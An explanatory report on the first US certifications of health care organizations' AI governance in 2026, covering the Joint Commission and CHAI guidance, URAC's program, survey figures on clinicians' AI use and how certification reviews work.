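# Hackensack Meridian Health and the first certifications for responsible use of AI in US health care

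## Who inspects US health care, and why they began to inspect its use of AI

In the summer of 2026, two private bodies that inspect US health care organizations gave their first approvals of how organizations manage AI. On July 29, Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, announced that it was the first network in the country to earn the Joint Commission's certification for responsible use of AI. On August 3, URAC, which accredits pharmacies, health plans and care management firms, named the first three companies to pass its AI review. Guidehealth uses AI to connect patients with care programs and support care management nurses, RediMinds uses it to manage cases at its dispute resolution center, and SandsRx uses it in daily pharmacy operations.

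Both reviews concern AI governance, meaning the rules, people and procedures by which an organization chooses, checks, monitors and retires its AI tools. The Joint Commission does not certify AI products, so a hospital could hold its certificate and still run a tool that performs badly. The weight such an approval deserves depends partly on where the inspectors get their authority. In the Joint Commission's ordinary work, much of that authority comes from the federal government.

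### Accreditation, certification and Medicare

Accreditation is an outside body's approval of an organization, or of a whole line of its work, after checking it against published standards. The Joint Commission uses the word certification for the approval of one program or practice within an organization. In 2023 it introduced a certification for responsible use of health data (Joint Commission, 2023). When a hospital reuses patient data, for instance to develop algorithms, this certification covers how the hospital removes identities, limits use of the data, validates the algorithms, and informs patients. It does not cover the hospital's surgery or infection control. The AI certification is the same kind of approval. URAC calls its AI program an accreditation, but the different name doesn't indicate which review is harder to pass.

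Accreditation matters to hospitals chiefly because of Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers mostly people aged 65 and over. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety requirements. A state agency acting for the federal government can usually inspect the hospital to check that it does. Since Medicare's creation in 1965, hospitals have also been able to have a private accreditor inspect them instead, and the government then treats them as having met its requirements, which is called deemed status. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, decides which accreditors qualify. According to CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, an accreditor's standards must meet or exceed Medicare's, and its inspections must be comparable to a state agency's.

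CMS also reviews the organizations that inspect hospitals. In *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), CMS renewed its approval of the Joint Commission's hospital program until July 15, 2030. It first reviewed the Joint Commission's staffing, inspector training and conflict-of-interest rules, and observed a hospital inspection. The Joint Commission had to revise some of its procedures, including those for checking fire barriers. It must return to each accredited hospital unannounced at least every 36 months. CMS also randomly checks accredited hospitals itself, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)*.

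The AI certification is voluntary and is not part of the deemed status arrangement. CMS lets accreditors sell other reviews outside the work it supervises, and the AI certification is one of those. It does not count toward Medicare's requirements, and hospitals can go without it and keep their standing with Medicare. Applicants do not need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation either, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported. Because the Joint Commission issues both approvals, a patient who sees its name on a hospital's website has no obvious way to tell which one has the government behind it.

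### The three organizations

The Joint Commission is a nonprofit founded in 1951 and based in Oakbrook Terrace, Illinois. It describes itself as the country's oldest and largest standard-setting and accrediting body in health care, and says it evaluates more than 23,000 organizations and programs (Joint Commission, 2025). Its move into AI drew attention mainly because of its reach, as most hospital executives have already been through one of its inspections.

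URAC, also a nonprofit, was founded in 1990, according to TechRound's *What Does Responsible AI Development Look Like in Health Care?* Its clients range from small pharmacies to multistate insurers. It has a much smaller role in Medicare. CMS's list of approved accreditors includes URAC only for home infusion therapy, in which patients receive drugs at home through a vein or under the skin.

Clinicians founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) to reach agreement on what responsible use of AI in medicine should involve. CHAI publishes guidance but does not carry out inspections. By June 2025 it had 3,000 member organizations, including hospital systems, patient advocates, technology companies and start-ups. It worked with the Joint Commission on the guidance that preceded the certification.

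### What counts as a health AI tool

The Joint Commission defines AI broadly. The definition in its paper with CHAI, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, covers clinical, administrative and operational software that applies predictive or generative methods to patient care, to services that support care, or to running a health care organization.

Three examples show the range of these tools. A deterioration alert uses vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient will soon get much worse, and notifies a nurse when the estimate passes a set level. Documentation software drafts the visit note from the audio of a conversation between doctor and patient, and the doctor then corrects and signs it. Prior authorization software helps prepare the request that an insurer must approve before it will pay for a treatment. These tools can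 fail in different ways. An alert can miss a patient who is getting sicker, or sound so often that nurses start to ignore it. A drafting tool can put a symptom into the record that the patient never mentioned. An error in an authorization request may delay treatment without anyone caring for the patient knowing why.

The limits of the category are less clear, and the Joint Commission deliberately left them that way. In Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026), William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, recalled being asked whether a hospital laundry's AI-equipped washing machines needed to go through governance. He thought they didn't, because they make no clinical decisions, but that a CT scanner probably did. Each hospital decides for itself, so two hospitals could presumably both earn the certification with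 rather different ideas of what needs review.

### The gap the programs address

The Joint Commission says hospitals had been asking it for guidance on AI. In September 2024 it met with groups from across the industry, and it later surveyed the hospitals it accredits about what would help them. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, gave a more political account in Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. He said URAC had seen no need for an AI program while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, but after President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, URAC's leaders asked themselves who was looking out for patients.

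Two survey figures have since come to represent the problem: more than 80% of physicians use AI at work, but only 27% of clinicians know how their organization governs it. Healthcare Dive cited both together when it reported Hackensack Meridian's certification, and Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's chief executive, had cited the 80% figure at the program's launch. Both figures come from real surveys, but as cited they omit some detail.

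The 80% figure comes from AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which the American Medical Association published in March ("augmented intelligence" is its preferred name for AI). It surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about use, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed uses, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA's chart labels the combined 81% "any awareness or use". In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the AMA called this share "use" and said it had more than doubled from 38% in 2023. But the 38% counted only physicians who named a use. The comparable figure for 2026 is 72%, which is slightly less than double, and the list of uses was slightly longer that year.

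So "more than 80%" is somewhat too high as a measure of use. The 9% of doctors who could not say which AI tools their practice has are poor evidence of AI use, though their answer is rather good evidence of weak governance. Most of the use that physicians reported was reading and paperwork: 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care and 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, while 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

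The 27% figure is from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Wolters Kluwer sells reference and software products to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians (203 doctors and 152 nurses) for it from March 11 to 14. When asked whether their organization had a published policy for the authorized use of generative AI, 27% said yes, up from 21% a year earlier. This question is narrower than whether clinicians know how their employer governs AI, since it leaves out predictive tools such as the deterioration alert. The remaining 73% includes both people who said there was no policy and people who did not know. With a sample this small, the margin of error is nearly five points either way, so the increase from 2025 may be slight.

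The two surveys are hard to compare because one covered only doctors and the other included nurses. It is fairer to compare figures within the Wolters Kluwer survey, where 74% of doctors and 70% of nurses used generative AI at work at least weekly, still far above the 27%. Even clinicians who knew of a policy often did not know of the parts most relevant to safety. Of roughly 96 such respondents, only 35% were aware of guidelines for checking whether AI output was accurate.

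Policies also don't cover "shadow AI", the usual name for AI that the employer has not approved or does not know is there. In a separate survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 40% of health care professionals had come across unauthorized AI tools at work, and nearly 20% admitted using them, in some cases for direct patient care.

All this makes a reasonable case that hospitals need better governance, but a weaker case for certification. When the AMA asked physicians what would help them adopt AI, 88% rated it important that a trusted entity validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. The Joint Commission instead certifies that the hospital has a process for doing such checks.

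### From partnership to first approvals

The programs took shape over about fourteen months:

- June 11, 2025: the Joint Commission and CHAI announce a partnership to write guidance and develop a certification.
- September 15, 2025: URAC launches its Health Care AI Accreditation.
- September 17, 2025: the Joint Commission and CHAI publish their joint guidance.
- Late May 2026: CHAI publishes its governance playbooks, which turn the guidance into working procedures.
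- June 1, 2026: the Joint Commission launches its certification.
- July 29, 2026: Hackensack Meridian announces that it has earned the certification.
- August 3, 2026: URAC announces its first three accredited companies.

The partners had hoped to move faster. In September 2025, ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reported that they planned to release a playbook by the end of that year. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* later reported that the governance playbooks came out a week before the certification.

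### Which program was first

Both URAC and the Joint Commission have called their program the first of its kind. URAC (2025) did so when it launched its program in September 2025, eight and a half months before the Joint Commission's. The Joint Commission (2026) headed its announcement "First of Its Kind Exclusively Designed for Healthcare Organizations", which is true only because of the word "exclusively". Its certification is for health care organizations alone, while URAC offers one pathway for organizations that use AI in delivering care and another for companies that develop it. Hospitals could therefore get an outside review of their AI governance from URAC before the Joint Commission offered one.

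Other organizations in American health care had won approval for their AI governance before the summer's four recipients did. DirectTrust (2026), a nonprofit alliance for secure health data exchange, accredited two technology companies, D.A.W. Systems and ZeOmega, on June 9, seven weeks before Hackensack Meridian's announcement. Both received the lower of DirectTrust's two levels, meant for organizations that have AI policies but have not yet fully put AI to use. Hackensack Meridian is therefore first only among holders of the Joint Commission's certification, and Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx are first only among holders of URAC's accreditation.

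On December 2, 2026, Jeffries (2026) reported in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology would begin reviewing how imaging facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

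## The guidance and playbooks behind the Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission's AI certification grew out of the guidance it published with CHAI in September 2025 and CHAI's eight playbooks, published in May 2026. The guidance describes what a hospital should have in place to use AI responsibly, and the playbooks supply worksheets, templates and examples for doing it. Both are voluntary. The health care law firm Hooper Lundy, in *Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Release Governance Frameworks*, called the guidance non-binding and attributed uneven AI governance to a lack of federal or state requirements.

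### How the guidance was made, and what it leaves out

The Joint Commission drew a list of themes from its September 2024 meeting with industry groups. It then surveyed accredited hospitals and health systems, including outpatient settings and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. It also read academic research and reviewed existing frameworks, including CHAI's work, the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct for AI, a report by a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

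NIST wrote its framework for every industry, so little in it is specific to medicine. The Minnesota Department of Health's *AI Resource Catalog for Healthcare and Public Health* lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *Map*, mapping includes writing down what a system is for, who will use it and in what setting. A hospital needs that record before it can judge whether a tool built elsewhere suits its wards. NIST is now revising the framework, so one of the guidance's sources will soon be out of date.

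The Joint Commission and CHAI chose not to direct how companies build AI tools or to test whether any tool works. Their guidance can therefore help a hospital decide what to ask a vendor, but not which product to buy. It also sets no minimum accuracy that a tool must reach before a hospital uses it on patients. CHAI (2025) called the document a first installment, with more detailed material to follow.

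### Governance and patient data

The guidance has seven elements, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A community hospital buys an alert that pages a nurse when a patient's estimated risk of deterioration gets too high. The vendor developed the alert on records from a large teaching hospital.

**Policy and governance.** Before the purchase, the hospital should have a formal group responsible for choosing, checking and overseeing AI tools, including those embedded in other products. This can be an existing committee. Someone with suitable technical expertise should lead the work, and the hospital's board should receive regular reports on how the tools are used, their results and any problems. For the alert, the hospital should decide in advance who may change the risk level that triggers a page and who may turn the system off. If no one is clearly responsible, a failing alert could run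 for months because the nurses assume the IT department is monitoring it and the IT department assumes the vendor is.

**Privacy and transparency.** The hospital should protect patients' data from unauthorized release and have a way of telling patients and their families about its AI tools. It should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. Our hospital would have to decide whether to tell a patient on the ward that software is estimating the chance of a sudden decline. The harms here are exposure of private information and loss of trust if patients learn later that AI played a part in decisions about them. The Joint Commission and CHAI openly say they also want patients' confidence because it helps hospitals adopt AI. They recommend educating patients about the "use and benefit" of the tools, in a sentence that doesn't mention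 risks.

**Data security and data use.** Much of this element restates ordinary good practice: encrypting patient data, restricting and auditing access to it, checking regularly for weaknesses, and planning for breaches. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already requires hospitals to protect identifiable patient information and to sign contracts with outside companies that handle it. The element also addresses data with the identities removed, which HIPAA no longer covers. If the alert's vendor wants such records to train its next version, the contract should state what the vendor may do with them, limit the transfer to the minimum necessary, forbid any attempt to identify the patients, and let the hospital audit the vendor. The two organizations also suggest that contracts cover the tool's outputs, data on its local performance, and the right to make money from any of this. Otherwise,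 a vendor could receive pat
ient records for one purpose and use them for another, such as developing products to sell.

For this element the guidance also points hospitals to the framework behind the Joint Commission's own 2023 certification for health data.

### Monitoring, and why a tool needs local testing

**Quality monitoring** is the longest of the seven elements, and it starts before the hospital signs a contract. The hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the alert, how it checked for bias, and whether it is willing to adjust or validate the tool on a sample resembling the hospital's own patients. Testing a tool on the patients and data of the place where it will be used is called local validation.

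Vendors commonly quote an alert's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate for whom the alert goes off, and specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate for whom it stays off. In this hypothetical example, the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both the teaching hospital and the community hospital. The only difference is that 10% of patients deteriorate at the teaching hospital and 2% at the community hospital. The results below count at most one alert per patient.

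| Per 1,000 patients | Teaching hospital (10% deteriorate) | Community hospital (2% deteriorate) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 20 | 4 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Total alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The false alerts come from the patients who stay well: 10% of 900 at the teaching hospital and 10% of 980 at the community hospital. Those two numbers are close together, but the community hospital has far fewer sick patients to find. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate, the share of alerts that are right is

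(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

Nurses find a deteriorating patient at nearly every second alert at the teaching hospital, but only at about every seventh at the community hospital, where they may start responding more slowly. The vendor's figures were accurate at both hospitals. To match the teaching hospital's 47% without missing more patients, the community hospital would need a specificity of about 98%. Raising the risk level that triggers a page would reduce false alerts, but the hospital would probably miss more of the 20 deteriorating patients.

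A tool's sensitivity and specificity may also vary between hospitals, because patients differ in age and illness and staff record vital signs at different intervals. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to compare a tool's performance in real use with the figures the vendor reported.

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide presentation for health centers in New York, gives an order for doing this. The hospital first checks the tool's performance locally and runs a silent evaluation, in which the software works on current patients but staff do not see its output. A small pilot comes next, then wider use. The silent stage makes the alert easier to evaluate, because nobody acts on the alerts and the hospital can compare them with what happened to the patients. Once nurses respond to alerts, they may treat a patient in time to prevent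 the decline, which makes a correct alert look like a false one.

Hospitals need to keep checking a tool after it passes that test, because its performance can change over time, which is called drift. This can happen when the hospital opens a cancer ward, whose patients have different normal blood counts, when the laboratory replaces a machine, or when the vendor updates the software. The Joint Commission and CHAI therefore want hospitals to name who is responsible for monitoring, test tools regularly, keep their data current, and build a dashboard of results. Vendors and hospitals should also have a channel to tell each other about updates and faults, since an update may require an unscheduled check.

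How often a hospital should check a tool depends on how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A deterioration alert needs checking more often than software that drafts appointment letters. The guidance gives no interval for either, so a hospital could review the alert monthly or yearly and argue that it had complied.

### Reporting, bias and training

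**Voluntary, blinded reporting.** When the alert contributes to harm, or nearly does, staff should record it in the hospital's ordinary safety incident system. The hospital should then share the event confidentially with an independent organization that can pass on the lesson without naming the hospital or the patient. If a software update stopped the alert from reading one blood test, for example, each hospital using it might see a single missed patient and assume it was chance, while an organization with reports from thirty hospitals might notice the pattern. The guidance suggests using existing channels, such as federally listed patient safety organizations, which collect confidential reports, and the Food and Drug Administration's system if the tool is a regulated device.

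Reporting an AI-related harm requires someone to recognize that software was involved. AHRQ recommends adding AI categories to incident reports and training risk managers, because AI can obscure the source of a harm as well as contribute to it. The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that reporting should be voluntary because a mandate could burden hospitals and hold back innovation. That may be true, but voluntary reporting also allows hospitals not to disclose embarrassing failures.

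**Risk and bias assessment.** A tool can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. If equal numbers of younger and older patients deteriorate, the alert's 80% sensitivity could be 90% among the younger ones and 70% among the older ones. The guidance gives a similar example of a tool that was developed mainly on younger, healthier people and performs worse on older patients, and it warns that other cases are harder to notice. The hospital should find out whether the vendor's training data represented the hospital's patients, then check for differences in performance between patient groups itself, before and after the alert goes live.

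A hospital can collect the vendor's share of this information through a model card, a standard form that describes an AI tool. CHAI's version lists a tool's intended use and possible risks, Healthcare Dive reported, and CHAI keeps a registry where health care companies can look up cards. For our hospital, the card might show that the vendor had tested the alert only on adults, which would be reason enough not to use it on the children's ward. Because the vendor chooses what to disclose on the card, the guidance treats it as a starting point and tells hospitals to check for bias as well, alone or with the vendor's help.

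**Education and training.** The nurses who receive the alerts should learn how to use the system and where it falls short. At the community hospital, they need to know that about six alerts in seven will be false, but that they should check the patient each time. The system will also miss one deteriorating patient in five, so they shouldn't ignore someone who looks unwell just because no alert has come. Knowing this helps guard against both alarm fatigue and relying too much on the software. The hospital should document how staff will get this training and the tool's instructions. The two organizations ask hospitals only to consider teaching all employees about AI more broadly. CHAI's slides likewise list training on the particular tool as a "must have" and general AI literacy as "nice to have".

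### How much is left to the hospital

The seven elements contain the word "should" more than 40 times and the word "must" five times. Four of the five uses of "must" concern patient data, where the law already binds hospitals. The fifth concerns processes that hospitals must establish to categorize and document the risks and biases of their tools. "When possible" appears five times, including three times in the element on bias. "As appropriate" appears three times, and "when appropriate" or "where appropriate" another three.

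Some of this is the normal language of advice, but some of the wording determines what a hospital does. Telling patients about AI "when appropriate" could mean a personal conversation at one hospital and a line in the admission papers at another. Using representative data to look for bias "when possible" gives a hospital with no data analysts a reason not to look.

Organizations should interpret the guidance flexibly and fit it into new or existing processes as their circumstances require, according to the press release quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the aim was to make responsible AI usable in hospitals "no matter their resource level". Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who worked on the playbooks, said in CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026) that a large academic center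 may have plenty of staff for AI governance, while a rural hospital may be unable to develop a framework from scratch.

This is a good reason. If every hospital had to employ a data science team before switching on an alert, many small ones would have to go without alerts, or would produce the paperwork and skip the testing. But small hospitals may also need local validation most. Vendors are more likely to develop tools on records from big academic centers, and the alert worked much worse at the community hospital in the example because its patients were different. The guidance partly addresses this by letting hospitals get monitoring from outside companies or from the vendor itself, though a vendor has an interest in its own product doing well.

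### CHAI's eight playbooks

CHAI published its playbooks on May 27, 2026. More than 150 people working on health AI helped develop them, and more than 100 health care organizations collaborated, including academic medical centers, regional hospitals and community health centers, according to CHAI (2026). CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes three workshops in August and September 2025 and a survey, after which CHAI drafted the texts and then added templates and other tools. Participants could challenge the drafts in open feedback sessions. Lee said that nurses, for example, made sure the playbooks explicitly named them among the people who should have a say in AI governance. The 2025 guidance refers to clinicians, providers and staff but never mentions nurses, although they are the ones who would answer a deterioration alert.

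CHAI says the playbooks provide "baseline controls", which in compliance work are the specific practices that every organization should have, at a minimum, to keep risks in check. A control should be specific enough for an outsider to verify, such as "review each vendor's performance once a year" rather than "monitor AI tools". CHAI adds that each hospital should interpret the controls in its own context, so even these minimum practices may differ between hospitals.

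The first steps CHAI recommends in its slides are of this checkable kind. A hospital should create a formal intake process so that someone assesses every AI tool. It should write a checklist to complete before a tool goes into use, and decide in advance what would make it retire the tool. It should put AI-specific terms into vendor contracts and require vendors to be open about their training data. The playbook on third parties includes sample wording for those contracts from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. If our community hospital had followed these steps, then before buying the alert it would have asked whose records the vendor used and written down how many false alerts it would tolerate.

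CHAI also has a tool for sorting AI products by risk. To assess risk to patient safety, it rates a product low, medium or high on 11 factors, including the consequences of failure and the time available to step in if the output is wrong. The deterioration alert would rate high risk for closeness to the patient because a clinician uses it in making a judgment about care, while scheduling software rates medium. The alert would also rate high risk on data transparency if the vendor reveals nothing about the training data. It would rate low risk on human oversight, provided a nurse always assesses the patient before anyone acts.

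That last rating seems too generous. A nurse can review every alert, but when the software misses a patient, there is no alert to review. In the example, it misses four of the 20 deteriorating patients. A hospital that relied on the oversight rating alone could conclude that its nurses would catch the tool's mistakes, when they would catch only the false alarms.

The playbooks do not follow the seven elements one for one. The table matches them by the topics in CHAI's slides.

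| Element of the 2025 guidance | Closest playbooks | Shared topics |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | AI Policy; Organizational Structures | Acceptable use, committees, decision rights |
| Privacy and transparency | Responsible Data Management and Use; Education, Training, and Feedback | Consent, patients' data rights, informing patients |
| Data security and data use | Responsible Data Management and Use; Third Party Management | Data use agreements, vendors' data sharing, audit rights |
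| Quality monitoring | Responsible AI Lifecycle Management and Use; Third Party Management | Approval before use, performance monitoring, vendor reviews |
| Voluntary, blinded reporting | Responsible AI Lifecycle Management and Use; Education, Training, and Feedback | Incident reports, a channel for staff concerns |
| Risk and bias assessment | Risk and Impact Assessments; Third Party Management | Bias screening, risk levels, model cards |
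| Education and training | Education, Training, and Feedback | Training for particular tools and roles |

The Organizational Resources playbook has no corresponding element in the guidance. It covers budgets, staffing and sharing services with other organizations, which may well be the hardest part for a small hospital. Vendors also have their own playbook, while the guidance mentions them under several headings. The playbooks match the guidance least closely on blinded reporting. CHAI's slides cover incident reports and staff concerns but do not mention sending reports to an independent organization, which was the main point of that element.

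CHAI describes the playbooks as a framework for achieving the Joint Commission's certification, and Anderson called the two "tightly aligned", Healthcare Innovation reported. But the certification has its own standards in five areas, so a hospital that has worked through all eight playbooks still has to show the Joint Commission that it meets those standards. Merage Ghane, CHAI's director of responsible AI, told Healthcare Dive that CHAI plans to keep revising the playbooks and to extend them to others in health care, such as insurers.

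## What the Joint Commission's certification requires and how the review works

An organization earns the Joint Commission's AI certification by meeting standards in five areas and showing a reviewer that it follows its own rules. The full standards do not appear to be freely available, but the headings of the five areas are public, and officials, lawyers and trade reporters have described some of the requirements under them.

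### The five areas

The requirements in the table come from an interview two Joint Commission officials gave to Healthcare Dive, the health care lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026), and Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The last column matches each area with the 2025 guidance.

| Area | Requirements known so far | Elements of the guidance |
|---|---|---|
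| Governance | A governance structure; a written AI policy for the whole organization | Policy and governance |
| Data management | Processes to protect patient data from theft and unauthorized access | Data security and data use; privacy |
| Risk and bias reduction | A way to identify and reduce risks and bias | Risk and bias assessment |
| Monitoring, evaluation and validation | A registry of AI products, kept up to date; ongoing checks of quality and safety | Quality monitoring |
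| Transparency, education and training | Staff training by role and by use; support for informing patients and obtaining consent | Education and training; transparency |

The written policy, the most concrete of these, must define which AI tools the organization governs and which uses it permits or prohibits, and it must fit with the organization's other policies. At the community hospital with the deterioration alert, the policy would determine whether the alert needs review at all and whether a nurse may paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot.

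Other requirements are much looser, at least as outsiders have described them. One hospital could meet the requirement on bias by comparing the alert's performance in older and younger patients every quarter, while another might try to meet it by sending the vendor a short questionnaire. The guidance recommended specific checks, such as finding out whether anyone had tested a tool on the populations the hospital serves, but nothing public shows whether the certification requires them.

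### What became of event reporting

Six of the guidance's seven elements have a clear place in the certification; the exception is voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. None of the certification's five headings mentions it, and neither do the six domains Hackensack Meridian Health listed after its own review, which include patient transparency and staff training as separate items. The Joint Commission drew on CHAI's playbooks to develop the certification, and CHAI's slides on the playbooks also leave out reporting to an independent organization.

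The certification may still cover part of blinded reporting under monitoring. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI had already included under monitoring a process for telling the hospital's leaders and the vendor about adverse events and continuing errors. But that process keeps the information between the hospital and the vendor, while blinded reporting was meant to warn other hospitals.

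The guidance's argument for voluntary reporting was that a mandate could burden hospitals and hold back innovation. If the full standards omit outside reporting, the omission is hard to defend on those grounds, because certification is voluntary and a requirement would bind only the hospitals that wanted it. The Joint Commission could also have required a procedure for outside reporting and let each hospital choose which events to send.

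In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, opened its reporting network to AI errors, as Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026). If a software update caused the deterioration alert to miss patients, a certified hospital could report the error there. Going by the published requirements, it could also fix the problem without reporting it and keep its certificate.

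### What the certificate covers, who may apply and what it costs

The certificate covers the organization's practices. It does not cover any AI product or, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) noted, whether any use of one is appropriate. Suppose a hospital buys a good alert developed for general wards and switches it on in the maternity unit, where normal heart rates and blood pressures are different. A reviewer could ask whether the hospital had a procedure for approving that use and had followed it, but the hospital itself would have to find out whether the alert works for pregnant patients.

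A clinic can very probably apply for certification, though the Joint Commission designed the program mainly for hospitals. Fierce Healthcare wrote that any health care organization may apply, accredited or not, and Walders, the Joint Commission's digital chief, used a small clinic as a test case when he explained the standards to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare Innovation described the program as focused on hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems in the United States.

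Applicants pay a fee that depends on their type and size, according to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026). The fee amounts, the length of the certification and any renewal rules do not appear to be public. The Joint Commission's older certification for responsible use of health data lasts two years, according to its slides (2024). If the AI certification lasts as long, a hospital could replace or update much of its AI software before the next outside review.

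### How a tracer works

The Joint Commission reviews AI governance with tracers, the same method it uses in hospital inspections, except that the reviewer picks an AI tool to follow instead of a patient. In an ordinary inspection, the reviewer might follow one patient's care from the emergency department to the operating room to the ward, reading the record and questioning staff along the way.

Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, described the process in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). At our community hospital, it would go roughly like this:

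1. The hospital shows the reviewer its AI inventory, and the reviewer picks the deterioration alert.
2. The reviewer asks for everything connected with the alert, including the vendor's contract, the data the hospital used to evaluate it, the steps it took to introduce it, and its rating of the alert's risk.
3. The reviewer talks to the nurses who receive the alerts and to others involved, and asks how they use the tool, or whether they use it at all.
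4. If the answers don't match the documents, the reviewer looks further and tells the hospital's leaders about anything that could become a formal finding.

Klein's account covers the choice of tool, the documents and the interviews. The follow-up in the last step comes from the Joint Commission's *Cyber Resilience Readiness Certification Review Process Guide* (2026), which is for a program on keeping patient care going during a cyberattack. Reviewers in that program also look at training records for staff they meet during a tracer. The Joint Commission also uses tracers for much less technical subjects. Under its *Integrated Care Certification Organization Review Process Guide* (2024), reviewers use them to examine how clinicians communicate about patients and whether patients can get the care they need.

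Interviews can uncover problems that documents don't show. The community hospital's policy might require a nurse to see the patient within ten minutes of every alert. If the nurses have been silencing the alerts since March because most are false, the reviewer will learn this only by asking them.

But the method depends heavily on the inventory. A reviewer can't pick a tool the hospital hasn't listed, so the review will probably miss shadow AI unless someone mentions it in an interview. The reviewer also has time for only a few tools. The Joint Commission plans about five tracers per review in its cyber resilience program, but it has not said publicly how many an AI review involves.

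A hypothetical example shows how much five tracers could miss. A hospital lists 100 AI tools, and it has never properly checked 10 of them. If the reviewer picks five tools at random, the chance that all five come from the 90 well-checked ones is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 58%.

With a single tracer, the chance of missing the problem is 90%. A good reviewer wouldn't pick at random, though, and choosing the tools closest to patient care would improve the odds where mistakes matter most. A tracer is also meant to test the hospital's procedures rather than to find every neglected tool. If the alert went live without local testing because nobody enforces the rule, other tools probably did too. But a tracer is better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one. Five well-kept files are weak evidence about the other 95 tools, particularly if the hospital knew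 the reviewer was coming.

### An analogy: the health data review

The health data certification is the best public analogy for the rest of an AI review. The Joint Commission began taking applications for it on January 1, 2024. Members had asked for help with new technology, large amounts of data and the rise of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission unveils new health data certification*. The program concerns the reuse of patient data, so its requirements differ from those of the AI certification, and the AI review may follow a different timetable.

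Under the Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), one reviewer does the whole review by video in a single day, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. First-time applicants get 30 days' notice, and organizations renewing their certificate get seven business days. After introductions, the organization presents its goals and leadership. The reviewer then checks that the requested documents are complete. These include policies, an organization chart, and minutes showing that a patient and family council or similar group has discussed the use of health data.

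The reviewer and staff spend the rest of the morning, three and a quarter hours, on the organization's policies and how it carries them out. The tracer takes half an hour after lunch. In this program, it is a conversation with leaders, supported by slides, about security monitoring, improvement plans and what they have done with the results. This is less demanding than the tracer Klein described, so the analogy is weakest here. The reviewer spends another half hour checking whether staff are qualified, using at least three personnel files (or five, according to another page of the same guide).

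A health system can apply as a whole. If its hospitals handle the data themselves, the reviewer looks at a sample of them, and the certificate goes to the parent organization. An AI certificate for a large network might likewise depend on evidence from only some of its hospitals.

In the part of the health data review closest to AI, the reviewer verifies that the organization has a process for testing algorithms before use and again later, writes down how accurate each one must be for its purpose, and checks for discrimination by socioeconomic characteristics. Someone qualified must also determine whether an algorithm has been tested on the population it will serve, and which groups the training data over- or underrepresents. The reviewer doesn't run the algorithm or measure its accuracy. The organization chooses the accuracy it will accept, so our community hospital could presumably pass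 with an alert that is wrong six times in seven if it had decided beforehand that this was acceptable.

The review ends with a half-hour meeting at which the reviewer presents the findings and the organization can dispute them or produce more evidence. According to the guide for the cyber resilience program, the reviewer in that program then records every unmet requirement and places it on a grid by how serious the risk is and how widespread the problem is. The organization has 60 days to submit evidence that it has corrected the problem. The Joint Commission's central office decides within ten days of the review, so an organization can apparently be certified with some corrections still to make.

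Outsiders learn little of this. In the health data program, even staff at the closing meeting may see the preliminary report only if the chief executive agrees. The Joint Commission also forbids recording any of its reviews, including with AI transcription software. A patient who reads that a hospital is certified therefore has no obvious way to know how many problems the reviewer found, if any.

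### Why the standards leave so much to the hospital

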